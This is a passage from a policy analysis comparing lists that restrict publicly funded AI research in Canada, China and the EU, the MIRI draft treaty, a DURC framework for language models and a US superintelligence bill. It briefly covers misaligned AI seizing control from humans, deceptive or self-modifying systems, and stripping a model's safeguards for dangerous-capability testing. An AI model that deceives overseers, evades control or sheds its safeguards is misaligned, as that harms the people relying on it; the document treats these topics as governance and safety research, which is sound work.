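In an August 2024 briefing, the Government of Canada (2024) explained that the first version of the list covered only the highest-risk organisations with confirmed deep links to foreign security services, and that it might well add others. The United States had listed the Wuhan Institute of Virology but Canada had not, and officials had prepared the explanation that the US listing arose from an entirely separate issue. This matters when comparing lists of partners, including the US lists of entities of concern due under the 2026 pathogen policy, because one government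 can reject an institution over its safety record while another, concerned with military ties, accepts it.

A short list also leaves decisions to universities. The government warns that unlisted organisations may also pose a risk, and encourages researchers to investigate their partners themselves. A cautious university might therefore avoid many more institutions than the policy requires.

### How many applications Canada has refused

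The government has published no figures on refusals under the 2024 policy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada promised the first results for late autumn 2025 in its *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* (2025), but in July 2026 its web page for these reports still listed nothing after the 2023–2024 edition.

Figures exist for the older National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships, which have applied since 2021 to certain grants for projects with a private-company partner. Funders assess those projects case by case rather than against a list of names.

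| Outcome | July 2021 to March 2023 | April 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Funded with the applicant's plan for reducing risk | 1,029 | 691 |
| Funded with additional safeguards | 1 | 9 |
| Refused on national security grounds | 32 | 4 |
| Refused on scientific merit | 567 | 364 |
| Returned for administrative reasons | 110 | 72 |
| Total | 1,739 | 1,140 |

Global News reported slightly different figures from the industry minister: 36 refusals among 1,743 applications by November 2023. By either set of figures, security concerns stopped about 2 percent of applications in the early period and about 0.4 percent in the following year. In that later year, an applicant was roughly 90 times as likely to be rejected on merit as on security grounds.

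The fall in refusals could mean that applicants became better at managing risk. The share of applicants who correctly identified the risks of their own projects rose from 47 to 65 percent. It could also mean that researchers stopped proposing partnerships they expected the government to reject. The totals fit both explanations. They also aren't perfectly comparable, because the later period included a biomedical programme that the earlier one did not.

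The funders sent 24 of the 1,140 applications in the later period to Public Safety Canada for a full security review. The department found four too risky. All four involved both sensitive research and a company with public ties to states known to target universities and businesses. The department found another seven acceptable as they stood and wanted further safeguards for the other 13. Nine of those 13 won funding, and four failed on merit.

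Security reviews were slow. In the main programme, which covers partnerships in science and engineering, the funder met its normal deadline for 74 percent of decisions on projects that needed no security review, but for only 14 percent on projects that needed one. These reviews took ten weeks and began after the scientific assessment. The biomedical programme ran its security reviews first and met every deadline, but this meant reviewing four projects that then failed on merit.

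The 2024 policy should be faster, since most applicants only have to compare their ties with a list. It may also lead to fewer refusals, because a researcher who finds her partner on the list will either end the tie or not apply. The number of refusals would then be a poor measure of how many collaborations had ended.

### The reaction in Canada

Universities mostly welcomed the lists. Ian Milligan, who oversees research at the University of Waterloo, said in University Affairs' *Universities welcome clarity on national security rules* that it was helpful to see "clearly enumerated lists" of the areas and organisations that required caution. The association Universities Canada also praised the lists' clarity. The lists are much easier to follow than a general warning because researchers no longer have to judge for themselves which foreign partners the government would find too dangerous.

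Researchers and administrators raised mostly practical complaints with the Canadian government. They wanted more guidance on how to reduce risks and didn't know which office to ask. Funding for compliance was also uneven. In 2022–2023 the federal government gave 48 of the most research-intensive institutions about C$24.7 million for research security, which helped pay for the equivalent of 42 full-time staff. Institutions that do less research were not eligible, and the government suggested that they pool their resources.

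A more serious objection is that the policy could lead to discrimination. Internal documents described by FIPA, a freedom of information group in British Columbia, show that officials feared creating a chill within ethnic communities. A Chinese-Canadian professor is more likely than most colleagues to have studied in China or to have a co-author there, so a rule about institutions can affect her more even if it never mentions nationality. The government responded that nobody should use the policy to decide student admissions, and that excluding people because of their origin or ethnicity is discriminatory and does not improve security.

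The annual report finds no discernible effect of the 2021 guidelines on the diversity of successful applicants. In the science and engineering programme, the success rate of applicants who identified themselves as members of a visible minority rose from 59 to 70 percent. This is weak evidence because the guidelines applied in both periods, so the comparison can't show what happened when they began. The success rate also can't show whether some researchers had stopped applying. Detecting such a chilling effect would require a comparison like the one Furman and colleagues made for stem cells, and Canada's two lists are still too new for that.

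### China's second ethics review

China's list concerns research ethics and has little to do with foreign partners. In September 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review on a trial basis, effective December 1. The measures cover research on people and animals, and other research that could create ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. AI research often falls into this last group.

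The Measures apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies, whoever pays for the work, so they are not a funding condition. A Chinese technology company that develops a model with its own money therefore has the same basic duties as a university with a state grant, whereas Canada's rules would not cover a company that funds its own work.

An organisation that works in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including scientific experts, experts in ethics or law, and people from outside the organisation. An organisation without a suitable committee can ask another one to review its work. For projects that involve data and algorithms, the review includes data protection and whether the system will be fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. Two-thirds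 of the members present must vote to approve a project, and the committee should normally decide within 30 days.

For most projects the review ends there. But an annex lists seven activities that also need a review by outside experts. Four are biological or medical: creating new species that could have major effects, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, basic research that alters the genes of human eggs, sperm or early embryos, and clinical research on brain implants. The other three concern computing:

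1. systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect human behaviour, emotions or health
2. algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The organisation's own committee reviews a listed project first. If it is satisfied, the organisation applies to the local government or the ministry responsible for its sector, which appoints a panel of at least five experts. No member of the committee may sit on the panel. The panel checks the committee's work and normally responds within another 30 days, and the committee makes its final decision after considering the panel's opinion. The committee must then review the project at least every six months instead of every twelve, and the organisation must record the project on a national register.

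An organisation can skip the second review if another regulator must already approve the activity and considers ethics in its decision. This avoids duplication, but it means the annex alone doesn't show how many projects go before a panel.

China's three computing entries describe what a system can do and where it is used, while Canada's list names technical fields. A team that improves machine translation would have to sign forms in Canada but would probably not need a second review in China, unless its system could also influence public opinion. Self-driving software would probably fall under the third entry because its mistakes can kill people, but the same planning software would not if it were used in a board game.

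This approach is closer to what people fear about AI, but it requires a committee to predict a system's abilities before anyone has built it. "Highly autonomous" has no numerical threshold, and many general-purpose systems can shape opinion to some extent. A chatbot that answers millions of questions about politics surely can shape opinion, while a small research model with the same design has no audience. It isn't clear whether the committee should judge the model or the product it might become.

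The entry on public opinion also has a political purpose. Chinese internet regulators, who are concerned with political control as well as harm to users, use similar wording to decide which online services must undergo a security assessment. Reviewers who check whether an algorithm manipulates people can therefore also check whether it helps them organise against the government. The US National Science Foundation's exclusion of misinformation research raises a related problem, because both policies require officials to decide which kinds of influence on the public are legitimate.

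In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft ethics measures for AI. The draft kept the three computing entries and the second review. It gave more detail on what a committee should check in an AI project, such as whether the training data are suitable and whether people can understand and control the system. It also proposed local service centres that could review projects for organisations without the expertise, which would mainly help small companies. The ministry could change these terms before adopting them, and the 2023 Measures govern this research until a final version takes effect.

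China can enforce the review partly through its control of public research funding. Under its law on scientific progress, authorities can stop research that violates ethical rules, recover public funds and, in serious cases, bar those responsible from publicly funded research for a period. The last two penalties would not affect a company that uses no public money, but the authorities could still order it to stop the research.

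### Autonomous weapons in the European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development by companies and institutes in several EU countries, with an initial budget of nearly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which created the fund, excludes products and technologies that international law prohibits. It also specifically excludes the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack targets in strikes against people.

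In September 2018 the European Parliament called for international negotiations on a binding ban on weapons that attack without this kind of control. The exclusion put part of that position into a budget law, which was much easier than negotiating a treaty. It doesn't stop member states from developing such weapons with their own money.

Consortia that apply to the fund first assess the ethical issues in their own proposals, just as applicants in the US and Canadian systems give the first account of the risk. The European Commission then screens those assessments before it signs a funding agreement, with help from independent experts who include specialists in defence ethics. It sends proposals that raise serious questions for a fuller ethics assessment, which can lead to conditions on the project. The Commission must reject a proposal that is not ethically acceptable, and it can check again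 while the work is under way.

The regulation doesn't define meaningful human control. Suppose a consortium wants to develop a drone that searches an area for enemy soldiers and attacks those it finds. The project is plainly eligible on this point if an operator examines each target and gives the order to fire, and plainly ineligible if the drone attacks on its own and nobody can intervene. Its eligibility is less clear if an operator has ten seconds to cancel each attack, or approves a whole area and a type of target in advance. An operator who watches 50 drones at once, with ten seconds to cancel each attack, may not have much control.

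The word "possibility" makes the exclusion narrower still. On a literal reading, a weapon with an optional mode in which a person approves each target could qualify for funding, even if the army that buys it expects to leave that mode switched off. The Commission's reviewers could reject this reading because a control nobody will use is hardly meaningful. But they would have to predict how soldiers will use the weapon years later, after the consortium has finished its work, when the EU may no longer have any say.

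The exclusion concerns strikes against people, so it does not cover weapons that attack only equipment. A system that shoots down missiles without human approval could therefore receive funding. A system that destroys tanks presumably could too, although tanks usually have crews, and a strict reviewer could count an attack on a crewed tank as a strike against people.

The regulation also allows funding for early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. This exception is reasonable because a country facing a swarm of autonomous drones may have to respond too fast for an operator to approve each shot, and engineers have to understand the weapons to design defences against them. That knowledge would also help them build such weapons, and pathogen research has the same problem.

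The largest gap comes earlier in the research. Software that recognises people in poor light is useful for rescue work, border surveillance and targeting. The exclusion would not normally apply to a project to improve this software, because the project does not develop a weapon, although the ethics reviewers could still raise the matter. Public money may already have paid for the difficult part by the time someone combines the software with a warhead.

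### Horizon Europe and its successor

The EU's much larger civil research programme, Horizon Europe, does not include AI in its list of excluded fields. The 2021 regulation bars funding for human reproductive cloning, for heritable changes to the human genome (except in treating cancer of the testicles or ovaries), and for creating human embryos solely for research or to obtain stem cells. The Commission has also stated that it will not fund research that destroys embryos, but that it can fund later work on the resulting stem cells. The US government defended much the same distinction in *Sherley v. Sebelius*.

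AI projects instead go through review. Applicants complete an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI, and a proposal that raises serious concerns can have conditions attached or lose its funding. In the terms used for pathogen research, AI is on a watch list rather than on the unfunded list with the embryo fields.

A broader restriction is the rule that the main programme must focus exclusively on civil applications. The rule applies to the purpose of a project, not to every possible use of its results. A university can win funding for a robot that inspects bridges even though an army could adapt it to inspect minefields, but it cannot propose the minefield robot for the army. Applicants can easily satisfy the rule, because the same research on navigation or computer vision can often support a sincere civil proposal.

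The EU has been moving away from a strict separation of civil and military research. In April 2025 the Commission proposed allowing the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that supports start-ups, to back companies whose technologies also have defence uses. Its July 2025 proposal for the next Horizon Europe programme, which would run from 2028 to 2034 with a budget of about €175 billion, would allow more research with both civil and military uses. A related proposal would include defence funding in a new European Competitiveness Fund. All three proposals needed the agreement of the Parliament and the member states to become law.

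If the EU drops the civil-use rule, more of its money could reach AI research with military value. The exclusion of autonomous weapons would then matter more, as would whether it applied outside the defence fund. A civil programme that supports dual-use research might need its own clause excluding these weapons, whereas one barred from supporting military projects hardly needs it.

### One project under three definitions

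The three instruments differ in what they call AI research as well as in what they do about it.

| Instrument | What makes an AI project restricted | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's 2024 policy | It advances one of six technical fields and a team member has a listed tie | No federal grant until the tie ends |
| China's 2023 Measures | The system could influence opinion or behaviour, or make decisions on its own in a risky setting | A second review by outside experts |
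| European Defence Fund | It develops a weapon that attacks people without the possibility of meaningful human control | No money from the fund |

A university team building drones that search for earthquake survivors and choose their own routes would face different rules in each place. In Canada, the team members would have to sign attestations because the project would advance computer vision, a listed research area. One member's appointment at a listed institution would block the grant, however safe the drones were. China would not require a check of the members' foreign appointments for this purpose, but the drones would probably need a second review because they would act on their own near injured people. The EU could fund the project through Horizon Europe after an ordinary ethics check, and its weapons exclusion would matter only if someone proposed to arm the drones.

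Canada's definition is the easiest to apply but the least related to what a system can do. A grant officer can usually tell whether a project concerns machine learning, and can certainly tell whether a university is on a list. China's definition comes closest to describing dangerous abilities, but it depends on predictions and gives officials wide discretion. The EU's definition is the narrowest. It blocks very little harmless research, but it also allows nearly all the research that someone could later use to build the excluded weapon.

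None of these lists would stop a university from using public money to build a more capable general-purpose model. A Canadian team with no listed ties could do so after signing its forms, and a European team could if the purpose were civil. A Chinese team might need a second panel's approval. Refusing to fund research because of how capable the resulting AI might become would go further than these lists do, and so far has only been proposed.

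## Proposals to restrict AI research by list

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, want to stop work on more capable general-purpose AI. They have drafted an international agreement that would ban some AI research everywhere and forbid governments from funding it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis make a milder proposal to oversee research on language models much as the US government used to oversee dual-use biology. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI, regardless of who funds it.

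### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until someone knows how to build such a system safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

Scher and colleagues worry most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. An automated training process, rather than developers, sets the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how a model behaves, and nobody can say with certainty what the model will do in situations unlike its training. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could permanently take control away from humans, which they think would plausibly lead to human extinction.

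The United States and China would lead a coalition that nearly all other countries would eventually join. Its members would first limit the computation used to train a model. They would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no approval. The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models.

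### Restricted, Controlled and Banned research

The second limit applies to research. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, part of a version of the agreement on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines five areas of "Restricted Research":

1. improvements to the methods of creating frontier models (broadly, the most advanced AI models) that would make models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
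2. methods of training a model across scattered computers, or on widely available or consumer hardware
3. approaches to AI other than machine learning
4. advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
5. designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

A new international agency would have a Research Controls division that classifies all restricted work as Controlled or Banned. Each member country would have a representative in the division. Governments would have to monitor Controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They could not conduct Banned research and would have to prevent everyone else in their jurisdiction from doing so.

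A separate clause forbids governments from assisting Banned research in other ways, such as funding, teaching or publishing it. The Banned class would therefore be a list of research that is generally prohibited as well as unfunded, and the Controlled class would be a watch list.

Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with explicit exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars. But Article VIII is worded very broadly. An engineer who found a way to run frontier models on half the electricity would be doing restricted research, because the first area includes efficiency in use. So would a logician who wrote a reasoning program by hand. The article leaves most of the narrowing to the division, without giving it a test for deciding which research to ban.

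Under the MIRI proposal, the division could also change the definitions, and researchers could ask it where the boundaries lie. NIH used similar flexibility to relax its recombinant DNA rules within a few years. The division would probably need this flexibility more to keep up with new methods than to remove old restrictions.

### Why the drafters would restrict algorithms too

A model's abilities depend on its algorithms as well as on the computation used to train it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training an equally capable model n years from now would take 1/3ⁿ as many operations as it does today.

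If the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling to a third each year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations, the most the agreement would allow, could be matched with 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone could then train its equal without approval. The limit on chips would weaken even faster. To keep the same control, inspectors would have to lower the threshold from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. They would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

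Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could undermine the agreement with little warning. A successful alternative to machine learning might need far less computation still, which is why the list includes research on alternatives that don't yet work well.

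The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that progress would continue at the old rate. Researchers find better methods partly by training models, so a cap on training would probably slow the progress that is supposed to make the cap ineffective. But even at half the historical speed, the hundredfold gap between the two thresholds would close in a little over eight years, and the drafters want an agreement that could last for decades.

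### Monitoring the researchers

Governments can track chips more easily than ideas, so the proposal would also have them monitor researchers. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* would require each country to have a domestic agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the restrictions to them and penalises violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. Leonard Adleman's 1980 cryptography grant similarly required him to report such discoveries.

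The international agency could interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they lived and worked, and place auditors inside organisations whose projects were hard to distinguish from restricted ones. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had been doing restricted research.

Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A note to Article IX cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. But his estimate only counts people fit to lead a project, and a useful idea could come from a student. Overseeing even thousands or tens of thousands of people would be much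 harder than the NSA's voluntary review of papers by a few dozen cryptographers.

### Feasibility, lost benefits and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. They also think that leaders who understood the danger would act, because even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming that AI came to outperform humans at every task.

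The drafters' estimates suggest that a country acting alone would achieve little. If only the United States stopped, they expect the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. If one country refused to fund the five areas, that would do even less than a national halt, because private laboratories could continue the research.

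The plan is also becoming outdated as AI does more of the research. Scher and colleagues warned in November 2025 that if AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated a year later that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. This falls short of full automation, but it weakens the assumption that inspectors could control research by monitoring researchers.

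The drafters accept that even if the agreement worked, it would mean giving up useful AI abilities, end the American lead in AI, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. They hope for negligible damage outside AI, which seems optimistic for the two areas that concern chips. Better manufacturing methods for AI chips would often help make other processors too, so a ban could slow improvements in computers unrelated to superintelligence.

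Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computing and track scientists. Scher and colleagues concede this but think the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They propose shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. People who expect superintelligence fairly soon will find this comparison persuasive, but those who don't are weighing a definite loss of scientific freedom against a danger they consider remote.

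### Dual-use criteria for language models

In 2023, Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed treating research on language models as dual-use research of concern (DURC), a much milder measure than a halt. They kept the Fink report's general definition of DURC because nothing in it limits it to biology, but rewrote all seven specific criteria that the US biosecurity board, the NSABB, had drawn up.

| Biological criterion | Version for language models |
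|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Produces persuasive disinformation or deepfakes, or strengthens cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Outpaces countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking software |
| Resists treatment or evades detection | Makes digital systems behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways |
| Makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Disguises malicious code or intent, and generates text faster than people can control it |
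| Changes which hosts an agent infects | Cuts the cost of an attack, so that more people can carry one out |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | Makes society dependent on AI content and erodes trust in information |
| Creates a new agent or recreates an extinct one | Gives rise to new kinds of harm, or applies known ones in new ways |

Some of these carry over naturally. Malicious code that can disguise itself is a good counterpart to a virus that escapes detection, and a population that believes whatever a chatbot tells it is more susceptible in a fairly literal sense. The fifth fits poorly because the new version concerns the attackers, whereas host range in biology concerns the potential victims.

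A more serious problem is that the biological criteria describe what a particular experiment does to a particular agent, while the rewritten ones mostly describe language models in general. Under the 2012 policy, an official could pick out the few influenza projects likely to make the virus more transmissible. Nearly every project to improve a language model, however, would meet the rewritten criteria, because it would make the model cheaper to use or increase people's reliance on it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that language-model research as a whole can count as DURC, so their criteria are more useful for justifying oversight of the field than for choosing which projects to examine.

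This would do serious harm in an unfunded list, but they say explicitly that the label is not a call to prohibit the research. They recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse, attempts by independent testers to provoke harmful behaviour, better training data, and hidden watermarks that identify machine-written text. They also want developers, users and others to share responsibility under clear rules. A public funder could pay for the research and make several of these measures conditions of the grant. It could also fund research on some of them, such as watermarking.

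Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge drawbacks. Strict rules could stop researchers from publishing models openly and would burden less established teams most. The biological version was also worded in a way that scientists could hardly use, since they had to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage. The main developers of language models don't depend on public money, so Grinbaum and Adomaitis see much of the value of the DURC label as political, because it would show that governments take the technology seriously.

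### Forbidding misuse instead

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a study of dual use in language technology, summarises a broader argument against forbidding areas of science, made by Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope in 2009. Marchant and Pope argued that countries rarely agree on such bans and can't enforce them internationally. They also argued that legislators struggle to define a fast-moving field precisely and that their laws soon go out of date. In their view, nobody can reliably predict which discoveries will prove harmful, and interest groups may use a ban for their own ends. They would therefore allow the research and forbid its misuse.

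The MIRI draft partly answers these objections. It proposes worldwide enforcement because its drafters agree that a national ban would fail, and it would let a standing body revise the definitions as the field changed. Because the drafters cannot predict which discoveries will be dangerous, the draft covers whole areas of research, including harmless work. It is also open to the complaint about private interests, because the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement and could use limits on new chips and algorithms to keep other countries behind them.

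A law against misuse can prevent only harm that comes from misuse. Such a law suits a fraudster who writes scam messages with a chatbot, and banning chatbot research to stop him would be far out of proportion. But if the drafters are right about misalignment, the worst harm could come from a system that its makers built with good intentions and used as planned. The law would then have nobody to deter, and the courts might not survive to hold a trial. Kaffee and colleagues do not address this danger, because they define dual use as deliberate, malicious reuse and exclude unintended harm.

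The choice between restricting research and forbidding misuse depends largely on which harm one expects. For fraud, surveillance and propaganda, forbidding misuse is usually better, because it leaves the many legitimate uses alone and even severe damage leaves a society able to respond. For a system that could escape human control, restrictions have to come before anyone builds it. Engineered pathogens fall somewhere in between. The law forbids making biological weapons, but governments also restrict some of the research because one undetected violation could kill a great many people.

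Kaffee and colleagues propose a checklist for researchers, with questions such as whether their work could help with surveillance, military applications, oppression or manipulation, and whether an ethics board has reviewed it for dual use. They based the checklist on a survey completed by 48 people who work in language technology. Of these, 77 percent thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. The most common answer to a question about preventing misuse, at 31.8 percent, was that they took no steps. The sample is small, and people already worried about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so attention to dual use may be lower in the field as a whole.

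A checklist that researchers complete just before publication comes too late to change much. Kaffee and colleagues also describe an Ethics and Society Review board, which Michael Bernstein and others designed to examine AI projects when researchers submit their proposals. In a trial, the board's comments influenced the proposals. A funder that used such a board could ask for changes to a risky project before paying for it, without deciding in advance which areas of AI not to fund.

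### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on September 23, 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft.

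Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later announcement, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both descriptions also cover any system able to disempower humanity. The earlier one sets a much lower threshold, because it would ban a system that only equalled people at many tasks.

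The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. A federal agency would therefore not need to list these systems as unfunded, since even private funding would be illegal. But the bill targets systems rather than research, which is the target of Article VIII of the MIRI agreement. A mathematician who published a better training method might break that agreement but not the Sanders and Casar law, provided that nobody used the method to build a prohibited system.

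Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, because its sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers. This seems a fair reading, though Casar might accept some of that effect. He has said the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans" but would not pause all AI systems.

According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), certain company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. By comparison, a scientist who breaks the 2026 pathogen policy mainly risks losing federal funding.

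Some current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. Other critics say a pause in the United States would let China take the lead. In response, the sponsors want to make international agreements against superintelligence a goal of US policy, and Sanders points to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

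President Trump takes the opposite view. In his speech to the UN General Assembly the day before the sponsors introduced the bill, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". His administration relies on voluntary commitments from companies.

The bill's Senate version (S. 5493) and House version (H.R. 10538) were both still in committee in the Republican-controlled Congress after the November elections, Landes reports. Sanders plans to reintroduce the legislation in the session that starts in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. He thinks some Republicans might support it, but Trump could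 veto either bill.

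## Why AI research areas are hard to define

The MIRI agreement would leave an international committee to decide which AI research to ban, and Sanders and Casar have described superintelligence in two different ways. A public funder that wrote its own list would have the same trouble defining the AI research it would not fund. One way to see why is to define a restriction by material, by experiment, by outcome and by partner, then apply all four versions to the same grant applications.

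### Four rules and six applications

Each rule is a single sentence:

- Material: no grant may pay for research on an AI model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
- Experiment: no grant may pay for the development of more efficient ways to train AI models.
- Outcome: no grant may pay for research that could make an AI system much better at causing, or helping people to cause, large-scale harm.
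- Partner: no grant may pay for AI research by a team with a member who holds a post at a listed foreign institution.

The six applications are invented:

1. A hospital team wants to halve the computation needed to train software that finds tumours in scans. One member holds an unpaid post at a listed university.
2. Computer scientists want to build a tool that reads a language model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to detect when it is hiding something. They will test it on a very large public model.
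3. A laboratory wants to build AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to plan and run machine-learning experiments. The agents will look for better ways to train the mid-sized language model they run on.
4. A biology group wants to train a small model that designs proteins for new drugs. The training data will include toxins, and the group will publish the finished model.
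5. A team wants to test whether the largest models can help a novice make a biological weapon. It will first remove one model's safeguards to find out what the model can do without them.
6. Engineers want to use a mid-sized model to find security flaws in common software and repair them.

Counting a rule's errors means comparing its decisions with a judgement about each application. Panels might judge differently, but suppose a well-informed one would refuse the agents, because they could speed up AI development with little human involvement. It would also refuse the protein model as proposed, because anyone could use the published version to design toxins. It would fund the other four, with precautions for the weapons test and the security software.

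| Application | Panel | Material | Experiment | Outcome | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training for scans | Fund | Allowed | Barred (false alarm) | Allowed | Barred (false alarm) |
| Reading internal states | Fund | Barred (false alarm) | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Agents that run experiments | Refuse | Allowed (miss) | Barred | Barred | Allowed (miss) |
| Protein design | Refuse | Allowed (miss) | Allowed (miss) | Barred | Allowed (miss) |
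| Test of dangerous abilities | Fund | Barred (false alarm) | Allowed | Barred (false alarm) | Allowed |
| Finding and repairing flaws | Fund | Allowed | Allowed | Barred (false alarm) | Allowed |

The material rule gets four of the six cases wrong. The teams that study internal states and dangerous abilities need the largest models, because those are the ones people worry about, so the rule stops both. The agents and the protein model are below the threshold, so the rule allows them.

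The experiment rule stops the agents, which look for better training methods. It also stops the hospital team, because the team is developing cheaper training, even though it only wants to find tumours. The rule does not cover the protein model, because the biologists would train it in the ordinary way.

Only the outcome rule stops both projects that the panel would refuse. But it also stops the weapons test, which would create a model without safeguards, and the security software, because attackers as well as defenders could use it to find flaws. Reviewers could either allow or refuse the tool for reading internal states. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey of this type of research, warns that people could use such tools to make models better at deception or to remove their safety mechanisms.

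The partner rule stops only the hospital team, because one member's unpaid post counts as a listed tie. Nobody on the agent or protein-model teams has such a tie, so the rule allows their work. The comparison is a little unfair, because governments write partner lists to keep technology from foreign armies, not to identify research that is dangerous whoever does it.

A funder that refused every project caught by any of the four rules would refuse all six applications. Refusing only projects caught by both the experiment rule and the outcome rule would work better. It would stop the agents project without wrongly refusing any others, but it would miss the protein model. The 2012 US policy on dual-use biology similarly covered only work that matched both of its lists, and it also left some dangerous work uncovered.

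### General methods

AI research areas are hard to define because the same few methods turn up throughout the field. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes the success of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as part of a larger family. Researchers use comparable methods for protein design, medical imaging, weather forecasting and quantum chemistry. An entry on a list of unfunded areas covers all of these uses if it names the method, but only one if it names a single application.

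Agents raise the same problem. King sorts AI for science into four classes, from models that only make predictions to "AI Scientists" that form hypotheses and test them, and notes that the classes overlap. One agent, Coscientist, used a language model, internet search and code execution to design and perform chemistry tasks. Another, The AI Scientist, carried out computational research from the first idea to a written paper. A drafter could limit the restriction to agents that do AI research, but a team could probably develop most of such an agent for chemistry and later assign it AI research.

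Listing whole subfields by how dangerous they seem would also be crude. When Kaffee and colleagues asked language-technology researchers to rate from 1 to 5 how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, the averages ranged from 2.7 for text mining to 4.3 for applications. Research on ethics came second, at 4.1, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, scored 3.0. Some averages come from only a handful of answers, and people who study ethics may be quicker to think of abuses. Tasks within a single area also raised very different harms, so a funder that barred the highest-scoring areas would lose a lot of useful work, including research on preventing misuse.

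### Safety research and capability

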